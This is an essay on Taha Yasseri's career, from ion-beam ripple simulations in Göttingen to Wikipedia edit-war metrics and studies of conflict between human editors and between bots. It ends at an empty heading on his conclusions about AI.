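# Taha Yasseri: from physics in Göttingen to the sociology of humans and machines in Dublin

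## Physics training in Tehran and Göttingen, 2002–2010

Taha Yasseri (born in Tehran in 1984) is a physicist who works as a sociologist. He holds the Workday Chair of Technology and Society at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin, and heads their Joint Centre for Sociology of Humans and Machines, according to Trinity's *Professor Taha Yasseri*. Physics led him to sociology because the methods he learned for working out how large numbers of atoms behave together also apply to large numbers of people editing an encyclopedia, or to people and machines sharing a platform.

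Those methods come from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of a whole system from the interactions of its many parts. The pressure of a gas, for example, results from the combined impacts of very many molecules on a wall. Gases are fairly easy to treat because their molecules interact only weakly. Complex systems are harder, and their collective behaviour cannot be worked out by studying each part separately. A traffic jam that forms on an open road without an accident or a narrowing is an example of emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole that arises from interactions between the parts rather than by design. Where the equations for such a system are too hard to solve, physicists often use Monte Carlo simulation, a computer calculation that follows a process by drawing many random events according to set probabilities. Computational social science, the field Yasseri later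 joined, studies social behaviour with large data sets, mathematical models and computer simulation.

### Networks in Tehran

Yasseri's *Curriculum Vitae* of June 2012 lists a bronze medal in Iran's National Physics Olympiad in 2001, a bachelor's degree in physics at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran from September 2002 to July 2005, and a master's there from September 2005 to September 2006. M. Reza Rahimi Tabar supervised his master's thesis on localization in scale-free networks.

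A network is a set of points, or nodes, with links between some of them. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls off roughly as k^(−γ), for a fixed exponent γ, so most nodes have few links while a handful of hubs have many. Localization is a term from wave physics. A vibration, or the wave that describes an electron, is localized if it stays concentrated in a small region of the material.

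Hubs connect the two ideas. The simplest hub is one node linked to 1,000 outer nodes that have no other links. These links can be written as a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The table's strongest wave pattern has half its total weight on the hub and the other half split equally among the outer nodes, so the hub carries a thousand times the weight of any neighbour. Adding more outer nodes does not change the hub's half. A real scale-free network is more complicated than this star-shaped one, and whether its waves stay near the hubs depends on how the other nodes are linked.

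Yasseri moved to the University of Göttingen in January 2007 and completed his doctorate there in January 2010. His adviser was Reiner Kree and his co-adviser was Alexander Hartmann. His thesis, *Nanoscale pattern formation on ion-sputtered surfaces* (2010), examines why a beam of charged atoms fired at a flat solid surface can leave it covered in regular ripples. His CV lists computational neuroscience and the physics of polymers as secondary topics.

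### How an ion beam makes ripples

The effect had been known for more than forty years by then. *Ion-Induced Nanoscale Ripple Patterns on Si Surfaces* (Keller and Facsko, 2010) traces it to the 1960s, when Navez and colleagues bombarded glass with a beam of ionized air and found periodic structures 30 to 120 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Engineers would like to use such surfaces as templates for magnetic storage or for rows of metal nanoparticles. To do so they must control the spacing, which requires some understanding of what causes it.

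An ion that enters a solid sets off a chain of collisions among atoms, called a collision cascade, which spreads the ion's energy through a small egg-shaped region centred a few nanometres below the surface. Occasionally an atom at the surface receives enough outward momentum to break its bonds and fly off, which physicists call sputtering. A perfectly flat surface would erode at the same average rate everywhere, but real surfaces have hollows and crests. The ground rises around the bottom of a hollow, so ions landing nearby stop relatively close to the bottom. Ions landing near a crest stop farther from the top because the ground there falls away. The bottom of the hollow therefore receives more energy than the crest, loses more atoms and gets deeper.

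This process alone would amplify every dent. But heat makes atoms hop along the surface, and this diffusion wears down narrow bumps much faster than broad ones. Waves of intermediate width grow fastest, because diffusion removes the narrow ones and erosion amplifies the very broad ones only slowly.

Bradley and Harper put this into a quantitative theory in 1988, nineteen years before Yasseri started his doctorate. Their theory is linear, meaning that it holds while the ripples are shallow and that waves of different width grow independently of one another. Consider a faint wave of wavelength λ along one direction of the surface, and write k = 2π/λ. Its height changes in time as exp(Rt), with the growth rate

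R = |ν|k² − Kk⁴.

Here |ν| measures how strongly erosion favours hollows and K measures how fast diffusion smooths the surface. The rate is largest where its derivative, 2|ν|k − 4Kk³, equals zero. That gives k² = |ν|/2K, and so a preferred wavelength of

λ = 2π√(2K/|ν|).

With illustrative values of |ν| = 1 nm² per second and K = 50 nm⁴ per second, the preferred wavelength is 2π × 10, or about 63 nanometres, and its growth rate is 0.005 per second. After 1,000 seconds, a wave of that width has grown about 148-fold, a wave of 200 nanometres has grown only 2.6-fold, and any wave shorter than about 44 nanometres has shrunk. As a result, a surface that started with a random mixture of faint bumps now shows one spacing.

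The theory correctly predicts the direction of the ripples and their early exponential growth in many experiments. Keller and Facsko also list its failures. Ripples grow forever in the linear theory, but real ones stop at some height. The theory also predicts that the wavelength halves when the ion flux quadruples, yet some experiments find no change. Theorists have added nonlinear terms to describe the later stages. The resulting equations agree with one another early on but give different results for long sputtering times, where experiments were scarce.

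### The Göttingen simulations

A simulation can follow the surface into those later stages without using any of the competing equations. Hartmann, Kree and colleagues had built one at Göttingen before Yasseri arrived, described in *Long-Time Effects in a Simulation Model of Sputter Erosion*. It used the same assumption about energy deposition as Bradley and Harper, and at short times it produced the ripples of the linear theory. The ripples were clear after 30 atomic layers of erosion and fading by 300, and by 10,000 they had given way to a rough surface. When the team replaced the rule for how surface atoms settle, the ripples lasted through the longest runs. The two versions were practically indistinguishable at first, so a good match with early experimental data could not have shown which rule was right.

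Yasseri's doctoral work extended this program. Hartmann, Kree and Yasseri's *Simulating discrete models of pattern formation by ion beam sputtering* (2009) reviews the family of models and adds more realistic surface diffusion. Yasseri and Kree's *A Monte Carlo study of surface sputtering by dual and rotated ion beams* (2010) gives the fullest account of his work with these models. It examines several proposals for making better or more varied patterns by using more than one beam or rotating the sample.

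The simulated surface is a grid of 512 by 512 columns of atoms, all of equal height at the start. The program then repeats two kinds of random event:

- An ion starts at a random position above the grid, travels in along the beam direction and stops nine atomic spacings deep. Its energy spreads around that point in a bell-shaped cloud, twice as wide along the beam as across it. Each surface atom disappears with a probability proportional to the energy that reaches it, and on average an ion removes about seven atoms.
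- After roughly every 262 ions, each surface atom gets one chance to hop to a neighbouring site. The hop succeeds with probability exp(−ΔE/k_BT), where T is the temperature (about 400 kelvin), k_B is Boltzmann's constant and ΔE is the energy cost. Breaking one bond costs 0.18 electronvolts, so about one such attempt in 185 succeeds. An atom that steps down over an edge pays a further 0.15.

Time in the model is measured in ions, with one unit equal to one ion per column, or about 262,000 ions. With a single beam, short ripples appear after about three units, and regular ripples span the whole grid after six. The ripples are a clear case of emergent behaviour, because neither rule specifies their wavelength or direction.

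The physicist George Carter had proposed aiming two beams at the surface from exactly opposite sides. He expected their effects to cancel, leaving ripples whose height would rise and fall over time. Yasseri and Kree never saw this. The ripples grew much as they do under one beam, but they were longer and straighter and had fewer defects. Their slopes were also more even. On a measure that is zero for perfectly symmetric ripples, the average was −0.08 with one beam and 0.01 with two. The arrangement therefore looked promising for making more regular ripples.

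Beams crossing at an angle behaved almost exactly as expected from linear theory. Two equal beams at 90 degrees cause equal growth in two perpendicular directions and produce a square pattern. At any other angle, or with unequal beams, one direction grows faster and ripples dominate. When Yasseri and Kree made one beam twice as strong as the other, the ripples lined up close to the predicted directions. Joe and colleagues had already used perpendicular beams on gold in the laboratory and seen rather disorderly square patterns of dots when the beams were balanced, and ripples when they were not.

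Because two precisely balanced beams are hard to arrange, Vogel and Linz had suggested using one beam to make ripples, then turning the sample and making a second set across the first. Under linear theory, the old ripples should survive while the new ones catch up, leaving a grid. In the simulation, the beam direction turned by 90 degrees after nine units of time. The surface followed the theory for about one further unit. Then the old ripples collapsed, and the surface became smoother for a while although erosion was amplifying bumps in both directions. A square pattern appeared only briefly, around 1.5 units after the turn. Joe and colleagues had found the same rapid destruction on gold and no grid at all. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, since it matches an experiment where the linear theory fails and gives a reason why the grid is so hard to observe.

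The surface needed about 2.5 units to recover its old roughness after a quarter turn, which corresponds to a rotation speed of 36 degrees per unit. Yasseri and Kree predicted that this speed would matter for samples that rotate continuously, as they do in some instruments that need smooth surfaces. In the model, they tried speeds from a twentieth of this reference speed to fifty times it. At slow speeds the ripples turned along with the beam, and at high speeds a cell-like texture replaced them; in both cases the surface kept getting rougher. Roughening was slowest at an intermediate speed, about 3.5 times the reference speed, or one full turn every 2.9 units.

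### What had to come from the laboratory

All of these results depend on the assumption that surfaces erode and diffuse as the simulation specifies, but they can still test a theorist's reasoning. Carter's proposal rested on continuum theories based on the same account of sputtering as the program, but the simulation uses fewer approximations. When the cancellation fails to appear in the simulation, the theories' additional approximations may be at fault. The simulation also allows comparisons that no laboratory could make cleanly, such as between two beams that differ only in intensity.

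The simulations reproduce actual lengths and times less well. Hartmann and colleagues pointed out that they average seven atoms per ion, far more than the 0.3 to 0.5 in the experiments used for comparison. Since the wavelength scales as one over the square root of that number, the simulated ripples are about four times too short. Yasseri and Kree considered only conditions where erosion dominates diffusion, and they wrote that they had nothing to say about a puzzling result on gold. Joe and colleagues had seen structures there under two beams, although the continuum theory implied a smooth surface.

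The more serious problem was the starting assumption. In *Is keV ion induced pattern formation on Si(001) caused by metal impurities?* (2009), Macko, Frost and colleagues fired krypton ions at silicon in a very high vacuum and took care that the beam hit only the sample. At angles up to 45 degrees from the vertical, no pattern formed, and the beam smoothed existing patterns. When the team let a little stainless steel settle on the silicon during the bombardment, patterns appeared that resembled those earlier researchers had attributed to clean beams. Without the steel, ripples formed only at 60 degrees or more. Macko and colleagues concluded that the faster erosion of hollows was not the main factor in whether silicon stays flat. *Impurity in low energy Ar+ ion beam is the cause of pattern formation on Si* (2018) reported a later experiment with argon, in which a beam passed through a mass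 filter left the silicon flat, while an unfiltered beam made ripples.

The Göttingen program could not have turned this up, because it was built on the assumption that hollows erode faster, and its basic version has only one kind of atom. The silicon experiments don't refute it outright, since its grid represents no particular material and most of its runs with two beams used an angle of 50 degrees, which falls between the two ranges that Macko and colleagues reported. The group was also alert to such complications, though a modeller has to know, or guess, that a contaminant or a spread in the beam is worth including. In *Surfactant Sputtering* (2009), Kree, Yasseri and Hartmann deliberately added a small number of foreign atoms to the model and obtained new structures in three scenarios that otherwise gave ordinary ripples. They also showed, in *The influence of beam divergence on ion-beam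 induced surface patterns* (2009), that a realistic spread in the beam's direction can change the type of pattern.

Physicists still disagree about the mechanism. Simulations in *Atomistic simulation of ion beam patterning with crater functions* (2013) gave a key role to atoms that an impact pushes into a crater rim without ejecting them, and *Development of a multiscale atomistic code to investigate self-organized pattern formation* calls erosion negligible at low and intermediate angles. In other simulations, erosion is often the larger contribution. Yasseri's Göttingen post ended in July 2010, and by September he was in Budapest, modelling disputes between Wikipedia editors.

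## Budapest, 2010–2012: modelling disputes between Wikipedia editors

In September 2010 Yasseri became a postdoctoral fellow in the group of János Kertész, a statistical physicist at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. The post was part of ICTeCollective, a European Commission project. According to Dataconomy (2014), he spent his two years there studying the "socio-physical aspects" of Wikipedia's community of editors, with a focus on conflict.

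Yasseri changed subjects gradually. He had written his master's thesis on networks, and his CV lists him as a reviewer for Wikimania 2010, a conference of Wikipedia volunteers held in Gdańsk that July, while he still had his post in Göttingen. He didn't drop surfaces at once either. He and Kree put their simulations of paired ion beams online in September 2011, a year after his move. His CV also lists him as a Wikipedia administrator and oversighter from 2010 to 2012. Administrators can block editors and lock articles, and oversighters can hide material from an article's public history. He therefore had practical experience of banning and locking, the two remedies his models later examined.

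Yasseri (2024), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, gives a scientific reason for choosing Wikipedia. Social networks record friendships and likes but don't let users declare enemies, so researchers had very little data on hostility between individuals. Wikipedia, however, keeps every version of every article, including those that other editors overwrote.

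### Counting reverts

The group looked for reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article and so undo the edits made since. A program computed a short digital fingerprint of each version. If two versions had the same fingerprint, they had the same text, so the later one was a revert. The method works in any language because it doesn't depend on what the text means.

Reverts alone do not reveal a dispute, since editors also use them to remove vandalism. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, found about 1,750 reverts in the history of the peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin, and only about 1,040 in that of Liancourt Rocks, a group of islets that both South Korea and Japan claim. They therefore counted only pairs of editors who had each reverted the other, and gave each pair a weight equal to the smaller of the two editors' numbers of edits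 to the article. Vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits, so their pairs weigh little. The team also left out the heaviest pair, which might reflect a personal feud, and multiplied the rest by the number of editors involved. The score is

M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the edit counts of the two editors in a pair and E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts.

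Suppose three editors with 500, 300 and 200 edits have all reverted one another, and a vandal with 3 edits has traded reverts with the first. The pairs have weights of 300, 200, 200 and 3. Without the heaviest pair, the weights add up to 403, and multiplying by the four editors gives a score of 1,612. Without the vandal, the score would be 1,200. The vandal adds only 3 to the sum but raises the multiplier from three to four, which is one way vandalism can still inflate a modest score.

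Sumi and colleagues checked random samples of 30 English articles by hand. At a score of about 50, 27 per cent were controversial. The share was 60 per cent at 1,000, which became the group's threshold, and 97 per cent at 5,600. They concluded that less than 1 per cent of English articles were seriously disputed. Among the top 30 articles in each of five languages, 95 per cent of those selected by M were real disputes, compared with 89 per cent of those selected by counting the warning tags that editors attach to disputed articles. The tag count got all 30 right in English, where M got 28, but only 24 in Hungarian, where M got all 30.

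In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues also gave 60 articles to four human judges. The judges agreed closely with one another, and their verdicts correlated with M at 0.80. However, their checklist included discussion of reverts, so the test was not entirely independent of what M counts. The measure seems sound for separating the fiercest disputes from ordinary editing, but Sumi and colleagues acknowledged that it is much less reliable at low scores.

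### Settled, recurrent and permanent disputes

In the 2012 study, Yasseri and colleagues applied the measure to a January 2010 copy of the English Wikipedia. They started with 3.2 million articles and removed those with fewer than 1,000 characters or 100 edits, which left about 223,000. About 12,000 of these scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

Because M adds up past conflicts, it almost never falls. Plotted against the number of edits, it climbs during a dispute and stays flat in peacetime. The team found three kinds of history among the articles that scored above 1,000:

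- In a settled dispute, the score climbs slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The article on the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* followed this course.
- In a recurrent dispute, periods of peace and conflict alternate, as in the article on Iran. In a sample of 44 articles about solid facts, where news should matter little, the average distance between disputes was 1,300 edits.
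- In a permanent dispute, such as those over Anarchism and Barack Obama, the score keeps climbing without even a temporary agreement.

Most of the articles were either settled or permanently disputed. The share of settled ones fell as M rose, and above a million only permanent disputes remained. This is partly because M keeps rising while an article is in constant dispute, so a very high M is weak evidence that editors can't compromise on a topic.

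Disputed articles also differed in the timing of their edits. The team compared 20 highly disputed articles with 20 peaceful ones, all with an average of about ten hours between edits. In the disputed group, the number of gaps of length τ fell off roughly as 1/τ, so flurries of edits alternated with long silences. A simple simulation, in which an editor picked the next article from a list either by priority or at random, reproduced the timing in both groups. It matched the disputed articles when the list held 20 articles and the editor chose by priority 90 per cent of the time, and the peaceful ones when the list held 500 and the editor chose by priority half the time. This suggests that editors return to a few disputed articles on purpose and come across peaceful ones more or less by chance.

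In many articles, the five most active pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the controversy measure M. The exceptions were permanent disputes with very long histories, where different editors had fought at different times. Yasseri and colleagues concluded that newcomers and outside events kept these disputes going, and they hoped someone would build a model of the process.

### The most contested articles in ten languages

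Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2013), in *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, ranked articles by M in ten languages, using data from March 2010. These were the top three in each:

| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | George W. Bush | Anarchism | Muhammad |
| German | Croatia | Scientology | 9/11 conspiracy theories |
| French | Ségolène Royal | Unidentified flying object | Jehovah's Witnesses |
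| Spanish | Chile | Club América | Opus Dei |
| Czech | Homosexuality | Psychotronics | Telepathy |
| Hungarian | Gypsy Crime | Atheism | Hungarian radical right |
| Romanian | FC Universitatea Craiova | Mircea Badea | Disney Channel (Romania) |
| Arabic | Ash'ari | Ali bin Talal al Jahani | Muhammad |
| Persian | Báb | Fatimah | Mahmoud Ahmadinejad |
| Hebrew | Chabad | Chabad messianism | 2006 Lebanon War |

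Among the 100 most disputed articles in each language, politics accounted for 25 per cent, places for 17 per cent and religion for 15 per cent. The individual articles mostly differed between languages. Of the top 100 in English, 67 appeared in none of the German, French and Spanish lists. The team also sorted the ten languages into three regional groups, and only seven articles appeared in all three: Israel, Adolf Hitler, The Holocaust, God, Atheism, Europe and Evolution. The team compared articles by title, so it missed cases where editors in two languages fought over the same subject under different titles.

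The team took these lists to reflect the priorities of each language community. But a few stubborn pairs of editors can produce most of an article's score, and in a small edition their disputes may reveal little about other speakers of the language. The team suspected that individual editors mattered less in the larger editions. Subject labels can also mislead. Five of the ten most contested Spanish articles are about football clubs, but Yasseri later pointed out that some of these clubs have strong political associations.

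### A model of editors and their article

Physicists had been building models of opinion for years, but they seldom compared them with data. Kertész, Yasseri and their co-authors saw Wikipedia's records as a chance to do so. Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012), in *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow stated rules, used to see what their interactions produce. Each editor has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article also has a position on that scale. Like the Göttingen program, the simulation repeats two kinds of random event:

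- Two editors talk. If their opinions differ by less than a set tolerance, they meet halfway. Otherwise neither moves.
- One editor looks at the article. If it differs from the editor's opinion by more than a second tolerance, the editor pulls the article part of the way over. If it is closer than that, the editor leaves it alone and moves towards it instead.

In *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), Iñiguez, Török and colleagues defended using a single number with the example of Liancourt Rocks, where 0 and 1 can stand for the Korean and Japanese claims, but accepted that other topics have more sides. It is hard to see what the scale would measure in the article on Chile, or in the list of professional wrestlers that ranked fourth in English.

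For example, two editors might hold opinions of 0.25 and 0.9 while the article stands at 0.5. They tolerate a difference of up to 0.3 between themselves, and each move covers half the distance. They are 0.65 apart, so talking has no effect. If they tolerate a difference of up to 0.45 from the article, both accept it and move towards it. They reach 0.375 and 0.7 after one turn each, about 0.44 and 0.6 after a second, and both end up at 0.5.

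If the article tolerance is lowered to 0.3, the first editor still accepts the article and moves to 0.375. The second editor is 0.4 away from the article and pulls it to 0.7. That is too far for the first editor, who pulls it back to about 0.54. If they keep taking turns, the article ends up swinging between 0.55 and 0.725 indefinitely.

In the model, however, the computer chooses editors at random, so eventually one of them gets two turns in a row. Suppose the editor at 0.9 has just pulled the article to 0.725 and gets another turn. The article is now acceptable to this editor, who moves towards it, to about 0.81. When the first editor next pulls the article back to 0.55, the second accepts it and the dispute ends.

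Török and colleagues proved that, in their model, any fixed group of editors sharing an article eventually reaches agreement, even if some camps start too far apart to be reconciled by talking alone. This may take a very long time. If each edit changes the article only a little, a large group in the middle can keep it there despite edits from small groups at the extremes, and the time to agreement grows exponentially with the number of editors.

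This result depends on the rule that satisfied editors move towards the article, which the team assumed and did not measure. Without that rule, no article could satisfy editors at both 0.25 and 0.9, because the gap between them is more than twice the tolerance of 0.3.

Agreement in the model does not mean accuracy, because nothing in the model represents the facts of a topic. Iñiguez and colleagues found that with edits of intermediate size, the article swings from side to side and usually settles closer to one extreme than to the middle, even if most editors began in the middle. The Croatian Wikipedia is a real case of settled but unreliable content. According to *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), a small number of editors took over its governance, dismantled policies that supported neutrality and introduced far-right narratives and disinformation. They did this by controlling the rules, a form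 of power that the model leaves out.

### Newcomers and bans

In the basic model, a fixed group of editors always agrees eventually, so no dispute is permanent. Török and colleagues therefore replaced some of the editors with newcomers who had random opinions. Suppose everyone has settled on an article at 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.3. The 40 per cent of newcomers with opinions below 0.2 or above 0.8 will object. A single objector causes little disruption, because a few edits bring the article within that editor's tolerance. But if objectors arrive at both ends of the scale, the article swings between them and takes much longer to settle. If more arrive before it settles, the dispute continues.

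Permanent conflict replaces peace roughly when one newcomer arrives in the time that a fixed group would need to settle. This threshold depends on how often newcomers arrive, not on the size of the whole group. Editors who are less tolerant of the article take longer to settle, so on sensitive topics fewer newcomers can keep a dispute going.

Iñiguez and colleagues reproduced all three kinds of history with 640 simulated editors and matched the lengths of the peaceful periods in three real articles. This shows that turnover could cause permanent disputes, but not that it does. The team tuned the tolerance and the replacement rate to fit existing records, and it had no measurements of editors' opinions. News could produce similar curves, just as two different rules for surface atoms had produced the same early ripples in Göttingen. The 2012 study had named outside events as a cause, but the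 model includes none. A harder test would be to measure how fast newcomers arrive at an article and predict from that whether its dispute will last.

Wikipedia already locked contested articles, and the model gives a reason for doing so, because locking keeps newcomers out. Locking also preserves whatever version is in place.

*Understanding and coping with extremism in an online collaborative environment* (Rudas, Surányi and colleagues, 2016) modelled bans by giving every editor who changed the article a chance of being banned equal to the square of the distance between the editor's opinion and the article. An editor 0.5 away had a 25 per cent chance. A banned editor missed one editing turn but could still talk to others. The team expected bans to speed up agreement, but agreement took about 10 per cent longer under two of the three types of conditions they tried, probably because lost turns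 delayed the argument. Bans sometimes helped under the third type, which had a more tolerant group and larger edits. Those conditions most resembled Wikipedia, which weakens the practical case against bans.

Real bans can also remove people for good or give them time to calm down. Rudas and colleagues left out both effects and said that either might help. In his 2024 chapter, Yasseri states without these qualifications that banning extreme editors delays consensus. The simulations support this claim only for very short bans. Rudas and colleagues remarked that the best case would be to have no extremists, so their model gives little reason to think that permanent bans would slow agreement.

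## Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, 2012–2020: observing people and bots online

In 2012 Yasseri moved to the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies how the internet affects society. In FEED's *Genius Interview Taha Yasseri*, from about 2019, he said he was a senior research fellow in computational social science there. His Oxford Internet Institute profile also lists a Turing Fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, and a research fellowship at Wolfson College, Oxford, but gives no starting date for either. The September 2016 preprint of *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) lists the Turing among his affiliations, so he was there by then. He left Oxford in July 2020 to become an associate professor of sociology at University College Dublin.

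His research broadened at Oxford, though he often still used Wikipedia data. He studied how online petitions gain signatures, and whether traffic to Wikipedia articles helps predict election results. In a 2017 study of collective memory, he and his colleagues examined how a new plane crash leads people to read articles about earlier ones. He also studied online dating and how mobile apps were changing it.

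### *Political Turbulence*

Yasseri wrote *Political Turbulence* (2015) with Helen Margetts, Peter John and Scott Hale. The book is about how very small political acts, such as sharing a post or "liking" a cause, can set off chain reactions. According to a 2017 press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, it shows that most attempts at collective action online fail, and that the few successes can be dramatic but are unpredictable and often don't last. Some of the book's evidence came from experiments, a method that later became central to Yasseri's work. These experiments tested how social media influence a person's decision to take part, and which personality types will join a campaign while it still has few supporters.

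The book won the Political Studies Association's W. J. M. Mackenzie Book Prize in 2017. The *Books* page on Yasseri's website dates the prize to 2016, but the press release reports the award on 5 December 2017, and the Association's call for nominations for 2018 names the book as the previous year's winner. His website also overstates the book's recognition by calling it the Guardian's book of the year for 2016. Margetts reported in *Political Turbulence one of the ‘best political books of 2016’* (2016) that Gaby Hinsliff included it in her column on the year's best political books, describing it as a "dry tome" and one of the most useful things she had read all year.

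### Repeated attack, retaliation and defence

In Budapest, Yasseri had used reverts to find disputed articles. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri used them in *Dynamics of Disagreement* (2016) to study how editors treat one another. They collected about 4.7 million reverts among registered human editors in 13 language editions, from January 2001 to October 2011, and looked for pairs of reverts within 24 hours of each other. For example, after Ann reverts Ben, she may revert him again, Ben may revert her, or a third editor may revert Ann.

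Busy editors will produce many such pairs by chance, so the team made a comparison set by shuffling the times of each editor's reverts within a 24-hour window, without changing who had reverted whom. Repeated attacks, retaliation and third-party defence were all more common in the real data than in the shuffled data. The team found no sign that editors who had been reverted responded by reverting someone else, or that others joined in reverting them.

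The team measured experience by the number of edits an editor had made so far. Experience was most clearly linked to retaliation, which tended to occur between editors with similar experience, as psychological theories of rivalry would suggest. Up to half of the retaliatory reverts were in a different article from the first revert, so the editors who made those were not simply restoring their own text. The Chinese and Japanese editions were exceptions, with no more retaliation than chance would produce. Experience was less clearly linked to repeated attacks. Attackers usually had more experience than their targets, but in most languages this was true to a similar degree for reverts in general.

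Third-party defenders had less experience, on average, than either of the other two editors. The team suggested they might be daring newcomers, or second accounts that the reverted editors secretly ran. In his 2024 chapter, Yasseri describes the defender as typically much more experienced than the others, which contradicts the study's finding.

### *Even good bots fight*

For that study, the team had removed bots, which are programs that act on an online platform without a person approving each action. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined the bots in the same 13 Wikipedia editions from 2001 to 2010. Wikipedia's bots fix spelling, undo vandalism and link articles on the same topic in different languages. In 2014 they made about 15 per cent of all edits.

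To find the bots, the team listed every account with some spelling of "bot" in its name and added those that Wikipedia recorded as active bots. This gave 6,627 candidates. The team then checked their user pages for a link to a human owner, partly by hand, and kept 1,549. They detected reverts by the fingerprint method from Budapest and treated each one as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after the restored version.

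Over the ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. But bots also make far more edits. The table shows the editions with the lowest and highest figures, per bot and per edit.

| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Reverts of other bots, per 1,000 edits | Bot pairs with reverts in both directions | Human pairs with reverts in both directions |
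|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 2 | 46% | 9% |
| German | 24 | 4 | 43% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 57% | 9% |
| Arabic | 162 | 11 | 60% | 8% |

Portuguese bots reverted one another almost eight times as often per bot as German bots, but only about one and a half times as often per edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that the difference disappears after accounting for editing volume. The English bots, with 105 reverts each, had the lowest rate per edit of all 13 editions. Human editors of the English edition reverted one another about 79 times per 1,000 edits, roughly forty times the rate for bots.

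Bots and people also differed in pace. The typical gap between successive reverts by a pair of bots was a month, whereas human gaps clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and a year. People can get an alert as soon as someone changes an article they follow, but a bot works through many articles and may take weeks to return to one. Two bots could also keep reverting each other for years. In Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (2017), Yasseri said that human conflicts intensify quickly and then disappear, while bots undo each other's work steadily.

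Bots also reverted each other more evenly than humans did. The team scored each pair of accounts by how often the turn passed from one to the other, from 0 if one account made all the reverts to 1 if the two always alternated. Most human pairs scored 0, while many bot pairs scored well above 0.

Yasseri adds in his 2024 chapter that bots ignore status, since they carry out their instructions whoever made the edit. That is a fair description of how such programs work, but the study's data do not establish it. According to a note to the original results, senior accounts tend to revert junior ones among bots as well as people. The evidence is a weak negative correlation between the edit counts of the two accounts in each pair, about as strong for bots as for people. It shows that accounts with more edits tend to be paired with accounts with fewer, but not which of the two did the reverting.

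### How two helpful programs can undo each other's work

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describe a clear example. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day. For each link, it wrote out both the target article and the text to display, even when the two were identical. Every month or two, FrescoBot removed this duplication, and Mathbot restored it at its next daily update. The pair made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, although the links looked the same to readers throughout.

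Both programs followed sensible rules, and their owners did not disagree about what the lists should contain. But no version of the page could satisfy both rules, and neither program kept track of what happened on earlier visits. In the Budapest model, editors eventually agree because those who accept an article also shift their opinions towards it. A bot with fixed rules never shifts, so the exchange can end only when a person changes or stops one of the programs. In this case, someone raised the problem on a discussion page and the owner fixed it.

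Tsvetkova and colleagues thought something similar explained most of their data. Most of the reverts were between bots that maintained links between language editions, which had slightly different rules for naming articles. They wrote that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They also acknowledged that the disagreements were a small part of what bots did, and believed these disagreements had since ended. Wikidata, a shared database, had taken over the links between languages in 2013.

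### The replication

Geiger and Halfaker had each volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and both had worked for the foundation that runs it. They disputed that most of these reverts were conflicts. They pointed out that bot owners did have a way to coordinate, since the English edition and many others require approval for each new bot task. They built a new data set of 561,936 reverts between bots on articles, covering seven of the 13 editions up to the end of 2016. They then read the discussions and edit histories behind individual cases.

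One case was a pair of bots that the original team had mentioned in interviews as an example of conflict. Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States has many alternative titles, pages that redirect readers to it. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash, and Xqbot updated an alternative title to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the alternative title back. This counts as a revert, but the two bots were running the same code and doing the same job, so any disagreement was between the editors who had renamed the article.

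Geiger and Halfaker sorted the rest by the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits, and checked random samples by hand. Updates to alternative titles and to links between languages made up about 96 per cent of the total. They concluded that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were conflicts, and a stricter count gave about 0.5 per cent. People had already noticed and resolved every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined.

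In 93.9 per cent of cases, the second bot never reverted the first one back on the same article. The original study found high rates of reciprocation, but it used a broader measure. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocating if each bot had reverted the other at least once anywhere in an edition. Two bots that each update thousands of links will probably do so eventually, even if they never return to the same page. The slow, steady pace of the reverts also fits maintenance work, since the bots had to wait for someone to rename an article.

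The replication has weaknesses too. Its extra years include the move to Wikidata, when a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, with the approval of the communities concerned. Such a clean-up raises the share of reverts that got no response. Because many bots ran the same code, a clash between two naming rules could also go uncounted if a different bot made each revert. And the 0.5 per cent estimate counts all updates to links and alternative titles as maintenance, including about 27,000 reverts that came within 180 days and involved two bots that had reverted each other on the same page. But counting all of those as conflict would raise the share only to about 5 per cent. Geiger and Halfaker therefore have a much stronger case on how common conflict was, though the original study was right that a few pairs of bots can undo each other's work for a long time.

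Yasseri and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues come closest in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review that calls for a new sociology of humans and machines. They accept that bots reverting each other on Wikipedia rarely indicates a direct conflict of opinion, and is mostly routine maintenance or a reflection of disputes between the bots' owners. In his own chapter of the same year, Yasseri still presents the reverts as conflict and does not cite the replication. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner again give Wikipedia's bots as an example of software that can develop persistent conflicts.

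### What Yasseri concluded about AI

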